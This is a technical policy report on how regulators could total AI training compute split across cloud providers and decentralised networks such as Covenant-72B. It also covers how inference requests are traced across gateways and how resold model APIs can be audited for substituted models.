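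The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because each job may be only a small part of a run. Seferis and Fist suggest $10^{24}$ for a legal threshold of $10^{26}$. The same ratio would give $10^{23}$ for the EU's legal threshold of $10^{25}$, and all three parts of the example are at least 30 times larger than $10^{23}$.

These labels are cruder than those from classifiers that use power readings or chip counters. Seferis and Fist argue that crude labels are enough because disguising a job can only add activity to it, and can't reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth that training needs. This is convincing for compute but less so for bandwidth, which low-communication training was designed to reduce. Still, a job stays under consideration if it reaches any one of the thresholds. Crude labels also have an advantage for reinforcement learning, since a large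 job that only generates text would still count as "potentially training".

The second algorithm examines one customer's jobs together:

1. It chooses a period and collects the jobs from that period that might be training.
2. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran one after another.
3. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, $D$.
4. It adds up combinations of both kinds.
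5. If any of these totals reaches the legal threshold, or if the total divided by the time taken reaches a rate limit $R$, it marks the customer for inspection.
6. It repeats this for every period between the start of the customer's earliest job and the end of the latest.

Suppose that A and B train together for 70 days, and C then continues from their last checkpoint for 30 days. This would take about 2,090 H100s at A, 1,670 at B and 2,930 at C. Ignoring the rate limit for now, the algorithm would find:

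| Jobs | Relationship | Total | Reaches $10^{25}$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | At the same time, with data exchange | $9\times10^{24}$ | No |
| A and C | One after the other | $8\times10^{24}$ | No |
| B and C | One after the other | $7\times10^{24}$ | No |
| A, B and C | Both | $1.2\times10^{25}$ | Yes |

The algorithm needs records from all three providers. If any one of them doesn't report, the records from the other two add up to less than the threshold.

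The published version takes as input only jobs that are running or that the customer has already booked. If the customer books C's job after A's and B's have finished, those two won't be included. A working system would have to keep finished jobs on record, presumably for at least 18 months, the longest that Seferis and Fist expect a developer to spend training a frontier model.

The algorithm also adds up consecutive jobs without checking whether they are related. It would flag a company for inspection if it trained four separate models in a row, each with $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, even though no model came near the threshold. It would also flag a customer that kept 1,000 H100s busy for about ten months with any kind of work. A flag is a reason to ask the customer for an explanation, but it is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

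### What the method assumes

The assumption that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training may be true of the very largest runs, but many more than ten companies could host part of a run near the EU threshold. The example needs fewer than 3,000 H100s at any one provider. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800 GPUs for its V3 model, according to Erben and colleagues, and INF Tech's reported rental in Indonesia was of a similar size.

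The method also assumes that all of a developer's accounts share one customer identifier. Seferis and Fist point out that cloud companies already collect names, addresses, card details and log-in records. However, each company collects them only for its own accounts. If C's customer is a contractor with a different name, the algorithm will find only $9\times10^{24}$ FLOP under the developer's identifier. The algorithm therefore needs the results of KYC checks that identify the party for whom the work is run.

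Providers would also have to share their records with each other or with a central body. Seferis and Fist say this only partly happens now, and that the main obstacles are political and legal. Ansari adds that billing data doesn't extend across providers or to companies' own data centres, and that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical check on reported compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would need other governments' cooperation. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily obtain usage records from their providers and submit them as proof. A regulator could then add up the submitted records, but wouldn't know whether a developer had left out a provider.

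Finally, the method has to detect that A and B are exchanging data. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold $D$ at the size of a frontier model times the expected number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude. At two bytes per parameter, a 200-billion-parameter model takes up 400 GB. If training takes a million updates, the product is 400,000 TB, and dividing it by 1,000 gives a threshold of 400 TB. Sites that synchronised every 500 steps would send about 800 TB each way, which is only twice the threshold.

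Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the algorithm can fail when sites train separate parts of a model. The exchange between those sites could be far below any practical threshold. The Commission's rules would still count all the compute because the parts end up in one model, so the algorithm could miss compute that the law includes.

### A rate limit of 230 chips

The rate limit is meant to prevent anyone from training a frontier model in less than three or four years without attracting notice. By then, Seferis and Fist expect, the rest of the field would have moved on. For the EU threshold and a period of 3.5 years, or about $1.1\times10^{8}$ seconds, the limit is

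$$R=\frac{10^{25}}{1.1\times10^{8}}\approx9.1\times10^{16}\ \text{FLOP per second}.$$

Dividing by the speed of an H100 at 40% utilisation gives

$$\frac{9.1\times10^{16}}{3.96\times10^{14}}\approx230.$$

A customer with about 230 H100s would therefore reach the limit. The algorithm for labelling jobs uses their "theoretical" operations. If that means operations at peak speed, about 92 H100s would be enough. By comparison, the US rule on remote access starts at 758 H100s.

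In the example, each of the three parts is at least seven times $R$. Each provider could mark the customer on the first day, so the rate limit would catch this run even if nobody shared records.

The same limit would also catch many other customers. A start-up that rents 250 H100s for one day uses less than 0.1% of the threshold amount, yet it exceeds $R$ while the job runs. The speed alone makes the job "potentially training", even if it only runs inference. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could have 400 customers of this size, and the algorithm would flag them all. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect that few companies can afford frontier training, but far more can afford 230 chips. With California's threshold, the limit would be about 2,300 H100s, which would be easier to manage.

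Ansari mentions a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that would produce fewer alarms. Providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold. Reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so a warning at 25% would come after 1.75 million H100-hours. A, B and C would each issue a warning before finishing their part of the run. The start-up with 250 chips would have to keep them all busy for more than nine months to reach that point.

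The disadvantage is that warnings come later, and each provider's share shrinks as the number of providers grows. If ten providers each hosted a tenth of the run, each share would be 12% of the threshold and no provider would issue a warning. Lowering the fraction would catch those shares but bring back some of the false alarms. Combining the providers' totals would be more reliable.

### How networks add up usage

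Internet and telephone companies routinely combine usage records from different machines, and sometimes from different companies. Many internet providers use a protocol called RADIUS. When a user connects, the access equipment sends a "start" message to a central server, and when the user disconnects, it sends a "stop" message with the duration and the amount of data. It can also send updates during the session. Each session has its own identifier, and a second identifier can link sessions that belong to one connection, for example when a customer combines two lines.

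A compute provider could track jobs in the same way, by giving all the parts of one run a shared identifier. But in RADIUS the access equipment assigns the identifiers, and a compute provider can't do this across providers because it can't tell which of its jobs belong to the same run as jobs elsewhere.

Telephone companies have dealt with the problem of separate companies, particularly for customers who use their phones abroad:

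1. The subscriber number on a SIM card begins with codes for the home country and the home operator. A foreign network can read from it which company is responsible for the customer.
2. The foreign network asks the home operator to confirm that the SIM card is genuine.
3. The foreign network records each call, text and data session, and sends the records to the home operator in a standard format, usually through a clearing house.
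4. The home operator checks the records against its own data and the agreed prices, and returns any that are faulty.
5. The operators offset what they owe each other, and one of them pays the difference.

Both companies have a financial reason to do this properly. The foreign network wants to be paid for every call, and the home operator doesn't want to pay for calls that never happened.

Cloud billing also has a common format now. FOCUS, an open specification from the FinOps Foundation, gives bills from different cloud companies the same column names and definitions. A line in a bill can include the account, resource, region, period and quantity. This would make it much easier to put GPU-hours from A, B and C in one table. But each cloud company assigns its own account numbers, customers choose their own project labels, and FOCUS was designed for customers, who already know which accounts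 are theirs.

| System | Shared identifier | Second record of the same event | Who matches the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIUS | Session identifiers within one network | Not normally | The internet provider |
| Roaming | Subscriber number on the SIM card | The home operator's records | The home operator or a clearing house |
| FOCUS bills | None across providers | The customer's own job logs | The customer |
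| One training run at several providers | None | Logs of data transfers at both ends | Nobody |

Compute has one of the features that make telephone accounting work. Provider and customer both record chip-hours, and each would object to a mistake in the other's favour, so the amounts on a single bill are probably reliable. If two providers exchange data, both can record the transfer too. But compute has no identifier that means the same thing to every provider, and no clearing house to compare the records.

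Providers A, B and C also have no financial reason to set up an exchange of records, because the customer pays each of them and they owe each other nothing. A foreign telephone network, by contrast, has to identify a visitor's home operator to get paid. A government would probably have to require the providers to exchange records.

### Matching records without revealing names

Providers would be reluctant to give competitors, or even a clearing house, a list of their customers. Seferis and Fist suggest using identifiers in place of legal names. Each customer's identifier has to be the same at every provider but must not reveal who the customer is.

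A simple method would be to apply a hash function, which turns a company's registration number into a string of apparently random characters. The same number always gives the same string. But company registers are often public, so anyone with the strings could hash every number in the register and look for matches.

Adding a secret key prevents this. In a method called an oblivious pseudorandom function, one organisation holds a secret key $k$ and helps providers to create pseudonyms without learning which customers they are for. The calculations use a type of arithmetic in which raising a number to a secret power is easy but working out the power afterwards is impractical:

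1. The provider converts the customer's registration number $x$ into a value $h=H(x)$.
2. It chooses a random number $r$ and sends $h^{r}$ to the key holder, who can't recover $h$ from it.
3. The key holder returns $(h^{r})^{k}=h^{rk}$.
4. The provider reverses the effect of $r$, which leaves the pseudonym $h^{k}$.

Providers with the same customer get the same $h^{k}$, whatever random numbers they chose, so the clearing house can match the pseudonyms without knowing the names. The clearing house must be separate from the key holder, because together they could create pseudonyms for every company in the register. The key holder must also limit how many requests each provider can make.

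The providers can hide the amounts of compute as well. In a method called secret sharing, each provider splits its figure into two random-looking numbers and sends them to two separate servers. Suppose the figures are in units of $10^{24}$ FLOP and the servers keep only the last two digits of any sum, so that 105 becomes 05:

| | True figure | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
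| A | 5 | 62 | 43 |
| B | 4 | 17 | 87 |
| C | 3 | 80 | 23 |
| Sum, last two digits | 12 | 59 | 53 |

Neither server can work out any provider's figure from its own column. Adding their sums gives $59+53=112$, which becomes 12, the correct total. With a more elaborate calculation, the servers could reveal only whether the total is above 10. The regulator would then use its legal powers to identify the customer, and everyone else's records would stay private.

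These methods protect the records but can't correct them when they're wrong. If A identifies the customer by the customer's registration number and B uses the parent company's, the pseudonyms will be completely different. Ordinary databases can search for similar names, but these pseudonyms have to match exactly. The servers also can't detect when a provider leaves out a customer, or tell whether the total belongs to one model or to several.

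### Accounting for every chip-hour

A treaty verifier could avoid relying on customer names by starting with the chips. Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting focuses on how many chip-hours remain unexplained, so the verifier wouldn't have to know who the customers are or which jobs belong together.

However, the scheme leaves little room for error. A country with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes 7 million of those at 40% utilisation, so the country would have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours. For a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP, 92% would be enough. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking the records by re-running some of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust, but they call setting one up "a tall order".

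The figures also apply only if the whole run takes place in one country. A run that used chips in two countries could fit within the unexplained hours of both, so the verifiers would have to add up those hours across every country in the treaty.

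## Training runs with no central operator

The methods for totalling the compute used in a divided training run depend on identifying one customer behind all the parts, but decentralised training may have no such customer. Dozens of people or companies each contribute a few accelerators, which they own or rent in their own names, and they can join or leave at any time. A provider that hosts one participant sees a small account with no visible connection to the others, and a list of participants may be out of date within a week.

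However, some of these projects pay their contributors and keep public records of contributions to do so. Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI presented in March 2026, is a well-documented example. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which is about $4.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP by the $6PD$ formula, or 5% of the EU's threshold.

### How Covenant-72B worked

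The run used Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in tokens for AI-related work. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers copy, so nobody can quietly alter old entries. Bittensor is divided into "subnets", each with its own task, and Covenant AI ran its training on Subnet 3. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone could register as a "peer" without approval, but that each peer was expected to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. *Templar's Exit*, an unsigned blog post from Own Your Mind, prices that hardware at $240,000 to $320,000.

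Training went in rounds:

1. Each peer started from the same weights and trained for 30 steps on data assigned to its account, within a window of 20 minutes.
2. It calculated how far its weights had moved, as in DiLoCo, and compressed the result more than 146-fold. In every block of 4,096 values it kept the 64 largest and carried the rest over to later rounds.
3. It uploaded this update to its own storage account at Cloudflare, an internet services company. All participants could see where the file was.
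4. A validator (a participant that puts up tokens as a deposit and judges the others) scored the updates and selected up to 20.
5. Every peer downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and applied the average to its own copy of the model.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and the validator selected 16.9 of them. The surplus was deliberate, so that a spare peer could replace one that dropped out.

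### Checking and paying for work

The validator has no access to a peer's machines, so it tests the update instead. The method, called Gauntlet, comes from an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe. If $L(\theta,D)$ is the model's error on a small batch of data $D$, and $\Delta_p$ is the update from peer $p$, the score is

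$$\mathrm{LossScore}_p=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta_p,D),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the trial step. A positive score means that the update reduces the error.

A peer could still copy somebody else's update, or submit the same one from several accounts. The validator therefore checks whether an update improves the model more on the peer's assigned data than on other data, which should be true of honest training but not of a copied update. Tests that need less compute check that the update arrived on time, in the right format and from a model synchronised with the others. Since scores fluctuate from round to round, the validator also keeps a long-term ranking of the peers.

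The ranking and the checks feed into an overall score $s_p$, which determines pay. In the 2025 design, a peer's share of the tokens was

$$x_p=\frac{(s_p-s_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (s_k-s_{\min})^2}.$$

Suppose four peers score 5, 3, 3 and 1. Subtracting the lowest score and squaring gives 16, 4, 4 and 0, so the first peer gets two-thirds of the tokens and the last gets nothing. Squaring is meant to encourage people to put all their GPUs behind one strong account instead of registering many weak ones. It also means a tracker can't infer a peer's compute from its earnings.

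### What the record establishes

The public record is good evidence that a certain account submitted a useful update at a certain time. It contains much less about the machines that produced the update:

| Fact about an update | In the public record? | Who else might know |
|---|---|---|
| Which account submitted it, and when | Yes | Cloudflare |
| Whether it improved the model | Yes, by the validator's tests | Anyone with the update and the matching weights |
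| How much computing it took | Roughly | The contributor |
| Which chips produced it | No | The contributor and any provider it rents from |
| Where the chips are | No | The same provider, and perhaps Cloudflare |
| Who owns or rents them | No | The same provider, and perhaps Cloudflare |

The actual hardware may differ from the expected hardware without the file showing it. At the standard batch size, eight B200s would have to run at about 24% of their 16-bit peak speed to finish an update in 20 minutes. Sixteen H100s running at 27% of theirs would produce the same update in the same time.

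The number of accounts doesn't show how many owners took part. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 accounts that contributed to the model, and call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an account can change owners. But one owner could also hold several accounts, which Gauntlet makes less profitable but doesn't rule out, so the true number could be lower as well as higher. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* claims that a smaller run in June 2026 used 128 machines with 128 different owners, but account records alone can't confirm that.

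Cloudflare is probably the best source for an investigator, since every peer in Covenant-72B needed storage there. It would presumably have account details and the network addresses from which peers uploaded files, though an address may identify only a cloud provider.

### A better total and a worse attribution

Providers' bills would have been a poor way to measure this run. A peer that took part in every round would have contributed about $2.8\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Seferis and Fist's cut-off for a job worth examining, scaled to the EU threshold, is $10^{23}$ FLOP, more than three times as much. Even if every provider had shared its records, their algorithm would not have combined these jobs, because it only adds up jobs from the same customer and these came from dozens.

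The ledger puts all the contributions in one place. Each accepted update should represent 30 steps on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 11.8 million tokens. With $n$ accepted updates and $d$ tokens in each, the total is

$$C\approx 6P\,n\,d.$$

The main phase of training used about 1.09 trillion tokens, which corresponds to roughly 92,000 accepted updates. A tracker could count the updates and compare the result with Covenant AI's figure without needing anyone's name.

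This total assumes that peers used the standard batch size, which they were free to change in the 2025 run. Lidin and colleagues could estimate only that the earlier model had trained on 100 to 200 billion tokens. The total also leaves out updates that the validator rejected. Covenant-72B averaged 24.4 peers per round, and if they all did the full amount of work, the network used about 44% more compute than went into the model. Bills would include this extra compute, so a law that relied on either bills or this total would have to specify whether rejected work counts.

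A ledger is useful for tracking compute only if the payments it records cover most of the work. After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, Subnet 3 became a contest in which the best model earns all the tokens until another beats it, according to TAO Daily, a cryptocurrency trade site. The losers may use a lot of compute, but they earn nothing, so the payments don't show how much they used.

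An ordinary bill is much better for attribution than the ledger because it has the customer's name, a payment method and usually the region where the chips are. The ledger has an account number instead of a name, and its payments come from newly issued tokens, so tracing them leads back to the blockchain rather than to a client who ordered the model.

### A run with a gatekeeper

INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, was easier to attribute. It was trained on 1 trillion tokens with up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. Prime Intellect admitted only contributors it had approved, so a regulator with questions about a machine could start with the company's list, though the list would not necessarily show whom each contributor was acting for.

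Prime Intellect also published a dashboard for its next model, INTELLECT-2. In April 2025 the dashboard listed 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). The run eventually used more than 800 machines, most of which generated practice answers for reinforcement learning. Ideally, a tracker would have both an approved list and a public ledger.

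### How large these runs are

In December 2025, Epoch AI surveyed training over the internet and found that the largest completed or ongoing runs used between $6\times10^{22}$ and $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Covenant-72B therefore set a record for size, but its compute did not exceed that range. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold a year for frontier training.

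As of July 2026, Epoch AI still gave xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. That is about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B, and newer models may have used more without their developers publishing a figure. If a gap of $G$ shrinks by a factor of $20/5=4$ every year, it closes in

$$t=\frac{\ln G}{\ln 4}$$

years, which is about five for $G=1{,}000$. Epoch AI gives five and a half but doubts that decentralised projects can find enough chips to keep up the pace, and expects no crossover this decade.

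It bases this on comparisons with other pooled computing. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached $2.43\times10^{18}$ FLOP per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4-generation models. The machines behind Bitcoin cost around $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of $3\times10^{27}$ FLOP. Bitcoin's token attracted that much investment, but an AI project's token might not.

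The survey's figure for the speed of Covenant AI's network looks too high. The survey puts it at $9\times10^{17}$ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. The batch sizes and round times in the paper imply about $7\times10^{16}$ FLOP per second, which would make the data centre more than 4,000 times faster.

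Several projects claim larger models. In June 2026, the company Macrocosmos announced a 100-billion-parameter training run in Cruz's *Orion-100B*, which it believed was the largest of its kind over the open internet. But according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, the run used 48 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, in five American data centres. At the 30% utilisation that Cruz reports, these chips would perform about $4.5\times10^{15}$ FLOP per second, roughly the same as one peer in Covenant-72B. They would take more than three years to match Covenant-72B's total training compute.

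0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, and has promised to repeat the run in public. A parameter count is a poor guide to compute without the number of training tokens. As an extreme example, greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a model intended for Subnet 3 whose 110 billion parameters were all still random. None of these projects has clearly used more compute than Covenant-72B.

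Orion-100B matters mainly because participants could contribute with little hardware. It split the model into 16 stages, so each participant needed one GPU instead of eight. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of such projects, reports that another company, Pluralis, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of GPUs, including gaming cards. Inventories of data centres and advanced chips would miss much of that hardware.

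### Who is responsible

Laws that impose duties on a model's developer depend on the model having one. For Covenant-72B, the obvious candidate is Covenant AI. Anybody could join the training run, but the company's team chose the model's design and data, extended the schedule when fewer peers than expected took part, and lowered a learning rate when progress stalled. The company itself also fine-tuned the finished model. It knew the run's planned size in advance and could have notified a regulator if the run had been large enough to require it. Because Covenant AI coordinated the run in this way, it was not fully decentralised in Kryś and colleagues' sense.

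A future run might have nobody in that position, and the other candidates are less convincing:

- The authors of the protocol write software that strangers can use without telling them. Holding them responsible for every later run would be like blaming the authors of a web server for every website.
- A contributor supplies perhaps a twentieth of the compute and has no say in what the model learns. Contributors could reasonably have narrower duties, such as identifying themselves or stopping when a court orders it.
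- Whoever releases the model is usually easy to find, since somebody has to publish it. But that happens after training, too late for a rule that requires notice beforehand. In Covenant-72B, every peer already had a full copy of the weights.

It is probably sensible to look first for a coordinator and, if none can be found, for whoever released the model, though a group that wanted to avoid responsibility could release it anonymously.

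### Openness and the off-switch

Kryś and colleagues worry that a fully peer-to-peer run would have no obvious point for intervening if the model turned out to be dangerous. Covenant-72B's run had several such points. All updates passed through Cloudflare, and in the 2025 design the validator with the largest deposit supplied the saved checkpoints and the list of selected peers. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Bittensor's governance documents also gave special permissions over the network to a "Triumvirate" of employees at the foundation behind it.

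A dispute in April 2026 showed that control can be unclear even to insiders. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor and accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off its token payments and running "decentralization theatre". Steeves replied that he could not suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), but did not answer the claim that he effectively controlled the three-person group that approves upgrades. A regulator who wanted to stop a training run on the network would have had trouble deciding whom to order to stop it.

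After Covenant AI left, other participants began reviving all three of its subnets from open-source code, and this work was under way by 11 April, MEXC reported. Subnet 3 has since produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a much smaller model. An order against the original coordinator might therefore have interrupted training without preventing others from resuming it.

Supporters see the same resilience as an advantage. Kryś and colleagues list as benefits wider access to AI, less concentration of power in a few companies, and training on private data that never leaves its owner. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark thinks decentralised training could move the frontier from a few large companies to a broader collective, but only if it catches up. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of those companies. He notes that Covenant-72B used perhaps 160 chips, while a frontier model uses tens or hundreds of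 thousands. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

The claim of wider access is only partly true so far, since few people have eight B200s. Openness has been more useful for outside scrutiny, because Covenant AI published checkpoints from during and after training and named its main data sources.

Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime. Epoch AI, however, concludes that rules aimed at large data centres can control only models larger than those decentralised projects can train.

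## Following inference requests across providers

An inference request usually finishes within seconds, whereas a training run can last for months. A conversation with a chatbot may consist of dozens of requests, and each can go to a different machine. Anyone tracing a request to the hardware that processed it therefore depends on records that several companies made at the time.

### The path of one prompt

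Suppose an employee of a law firm puts a question to a document assistant. The software company that makes the assistant has no AI model of its own. It buys access through a gateway, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt* (2026), a white paper from the network equipment maker, describes the usual stages:

1. The application adds hidden instructions and the earlier conversation to the question, and sends everything to the gateway.
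2. The gateway checks the application's key, enforces limits on length and usage, and writes an audit log.
3. A model router, often part of the gateway, chooses a model, a provider and a region. It weighs cost, speed and any rules about where the data may go, and can switch to a fallback if its first choice fails.
4. A server at the provider cuts the text into tokens. A scheduler groups the request with others in a batch and picks the GPUs, sometimes on another server.
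5. The GPUs read the prompt and then write the answer one token at a time.
6. The tokens travel back through the gateway to the application. Any of the companies may filter or log them on the way.

Each company keeps its own records. Retention depends on its policies and contracts, so the last column of this table is only a rough guide:

| Stage | Typical record | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
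| Application | The user's account, question and answer | Software company | Often until the user deletes them |
| Gateway and router | The application's key, model requested, provider chosen, tokens, price | Gateway company | Years for billing data; prompts briefly or not at all |
| Provider's front end | The gateway's account, model, region, tokens | Provider | Years for billing data; often about 30 days for prompts |
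| Scheduler and GPUs | Server, GPUs, waiting and running times | Provider | Often days or weeks |

The software company knows which user sent a request but not which GPUs processed it. The provider has that information, but its customer is the gateway. To link the user to the GPUs, an investigator needs records from all three companies, and the provider is likely to delete the most detailed ones first.

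### Why a conversation moves around

Most language models keep no memory between requests. The application therefore sends the whole conversation again with every new question, as *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) explains. Any server with the right model can continue the conversation, so the router can choose a different provider for each request.

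In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) found 21 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) for the open model Qwen3.8-27B on the gateway OpenRouter, and 16 for another open model, Gemma-4-31B-it. Many independent providers ran these endpoints, and some stored the weights at lower precision than others.

Providers have a reason to keep a conversation on one server. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache. A server that still has this cache doesn't need to reprocess the earlier part of the conversation. When Lin and colleagues held a 25-turn conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o five times, the official service reused cached results for 48.7% of the input and returned a single "system fingerprint", a code for the server's set-up. One gateway reused only 4.2% and returned four different codes. This is consistent with the gateway repeatedly switching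 between back ends, though the researchers also consider that it may have been shortening the conversation.

A single request can also use two sets of servers, because reading a prompt and writing the answer put different demands on the hardware and some operators separate the two jobs. The servers that read the prompt send their key-value cache to the servers that write the answer. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the cache takes up about 0.33 MB per token at 16-bit precision, or 2.6 GB for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. Moving that over a 100 Gbit/s link takes about 0.2 seconds, a good reason to keep both sets in the same data centre. A tracker with logs from only the servers that write the answer would see almost no sign of the work done on the prompt.

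### Distributed tracing

Software engineers already use distributed tracing to follow a request through many programs. Each program records a "span", which describes one piece of work with its start and end times. If one program calls another, the second program's span becomes a child of the first's. All the spans for a request share a trace identifier, so software can later assemble them into a tree.

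The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a standard format for passing this information on. It had become an official W3C Recommendation by February 2020, as Doty (2020) noted in a message following up its privacy review. The sender adds a line called `traceparent` to the request, such as this example from Dapr's *W3C trace context overview*:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

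The traceparent header contains a version number, a 16-byte trace identifier, an 8-byte parent span identifier and a set of flags. One flag indicates whether the sender recorded the trace. Dapr, a toolkit for connecting programs, passes on a trace identifier if it receives one and otherwise creates one.

In the law firm's case, the trace might look like this, with shortened identifiers:

| Company | Trace | Span | Parent | Work | Time |
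|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 0af7 | 51c0 | None | Handling the question | 9.2 s |
| Software company | 0af7 | b7ad | 51c0 | Call to the gateway | 9.0 s |
| Gateway | 0af7 | 3e92 | b7ad | Checking and routing | 8.9 s |
| Gateway | 0af7 | 77d4 | 3e92 | Call to the provider | 8.8 s |
| Provider | 94be | c208 | None | Serving the request | 8.7 s |
| Provider | 94be | e61f | c208 | Reading the prompt | 0.2 s |
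| Provider | 94be | 08ab | c208 | Writing the answer | 8.4 s |

The gateway accepted the software company's identifier but didn't send it to the provider, which started a new trace. Someone with all seven rows would still have two separate trees. If the gateway had sent the identifier and the provider had kept it, span c208 would belong to trace 0af7 and have 77d4 as its parent.

Even then, each company would store its own spans, so an investigator would have to obtain them from all three. Some might be missing, because busy services often keep only a sample of their traces. If each company kept 1% and chose independently, only one request in a million would have a complete record. Billing logs are a backup, because they cover every request. An investigator could try to match the gateway's log to the provider's by time and exact token counts, or by a request number if the provider returned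 one.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the details in a span, including those specific to generative AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which still had the status "Development" in 2026, recommends that a span's name combine the operation with the model requested. Other fields record the model that responded and the provider. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider's name may be wrong, because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them on to another provider, and the software that records the span may not be able to detect this. The name of the responding model normally comes from the server's reply, so a company that substituted a cheaper model could still return the expected name.

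### Testing which model answered

A customer can check the model name by comparing a service's answers with those of a reference model. In model equality testing (2024), the tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a successor that needs fewer queries. This test ranks each answer from the service among answers from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

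Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use much simpler questions. They ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours, and repeat this many times. Models have different favourites, even when told to choose at random. The test has three steps:

1. The tester asks the official service each of five questions 1,000 times and stores the results.
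2. The tester asks the suspect service each question 50 times.
3. For each question, a chi-squared test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two services behave identically. A formula then combines the five p-values.

With $J$ questions and p-values $p_j$, the combined result is

$$T=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T.$$

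Suppose that on one question the official model picks A 600 times, B 300 and C 100, while the suspect service picks A 15 times, B 20 and C 15. The p-value for that question is about 0.000002, which the method rounds up to 0.0001. If the other four questions show nothing unusual, with p-values of 0.5, they add zero to the sum. The combined p-value is then 0.0005, so one question on which the models clearly differ is enough to flag the service.

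The evaluation covered 16 models, each tested against the 15 others, with 1,000 audits of each of the 240 possible substitutions. For the four models with results broken down by number of requests, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct at 250 requests per audit. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The main weakness is that an honest service can fail after changing its settings. A hidden instruction or a search tool can also change the answers, and the test can't distinguish these changes from a different model.

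Mei and colleagues, who work for a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, designed their test to tolerate such changes. It also addresses a harder case, in which a service substitutes another model for only some of its answers. The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising it finds each token in an answer. If $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, $H_t$ the average surprise the model would expect there and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance, the answer's score is

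$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Honest settings tend to shift all the scores together. The method corrects for that shift by adjusting the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the service if the count is higher than honest settings would normally produce.

The researchers collected 143,955 answers and simulated audits of 200 requests. The new test wrongly flagged each of the 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions the researchers tried them on. But the new test caught the previous release of Qwen at most 7% of the time when that model came from its developer's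 own platform and wrote long answers. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude.

### What tests of real services have found

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They then tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. Eleven of the 24 endpoints appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised.

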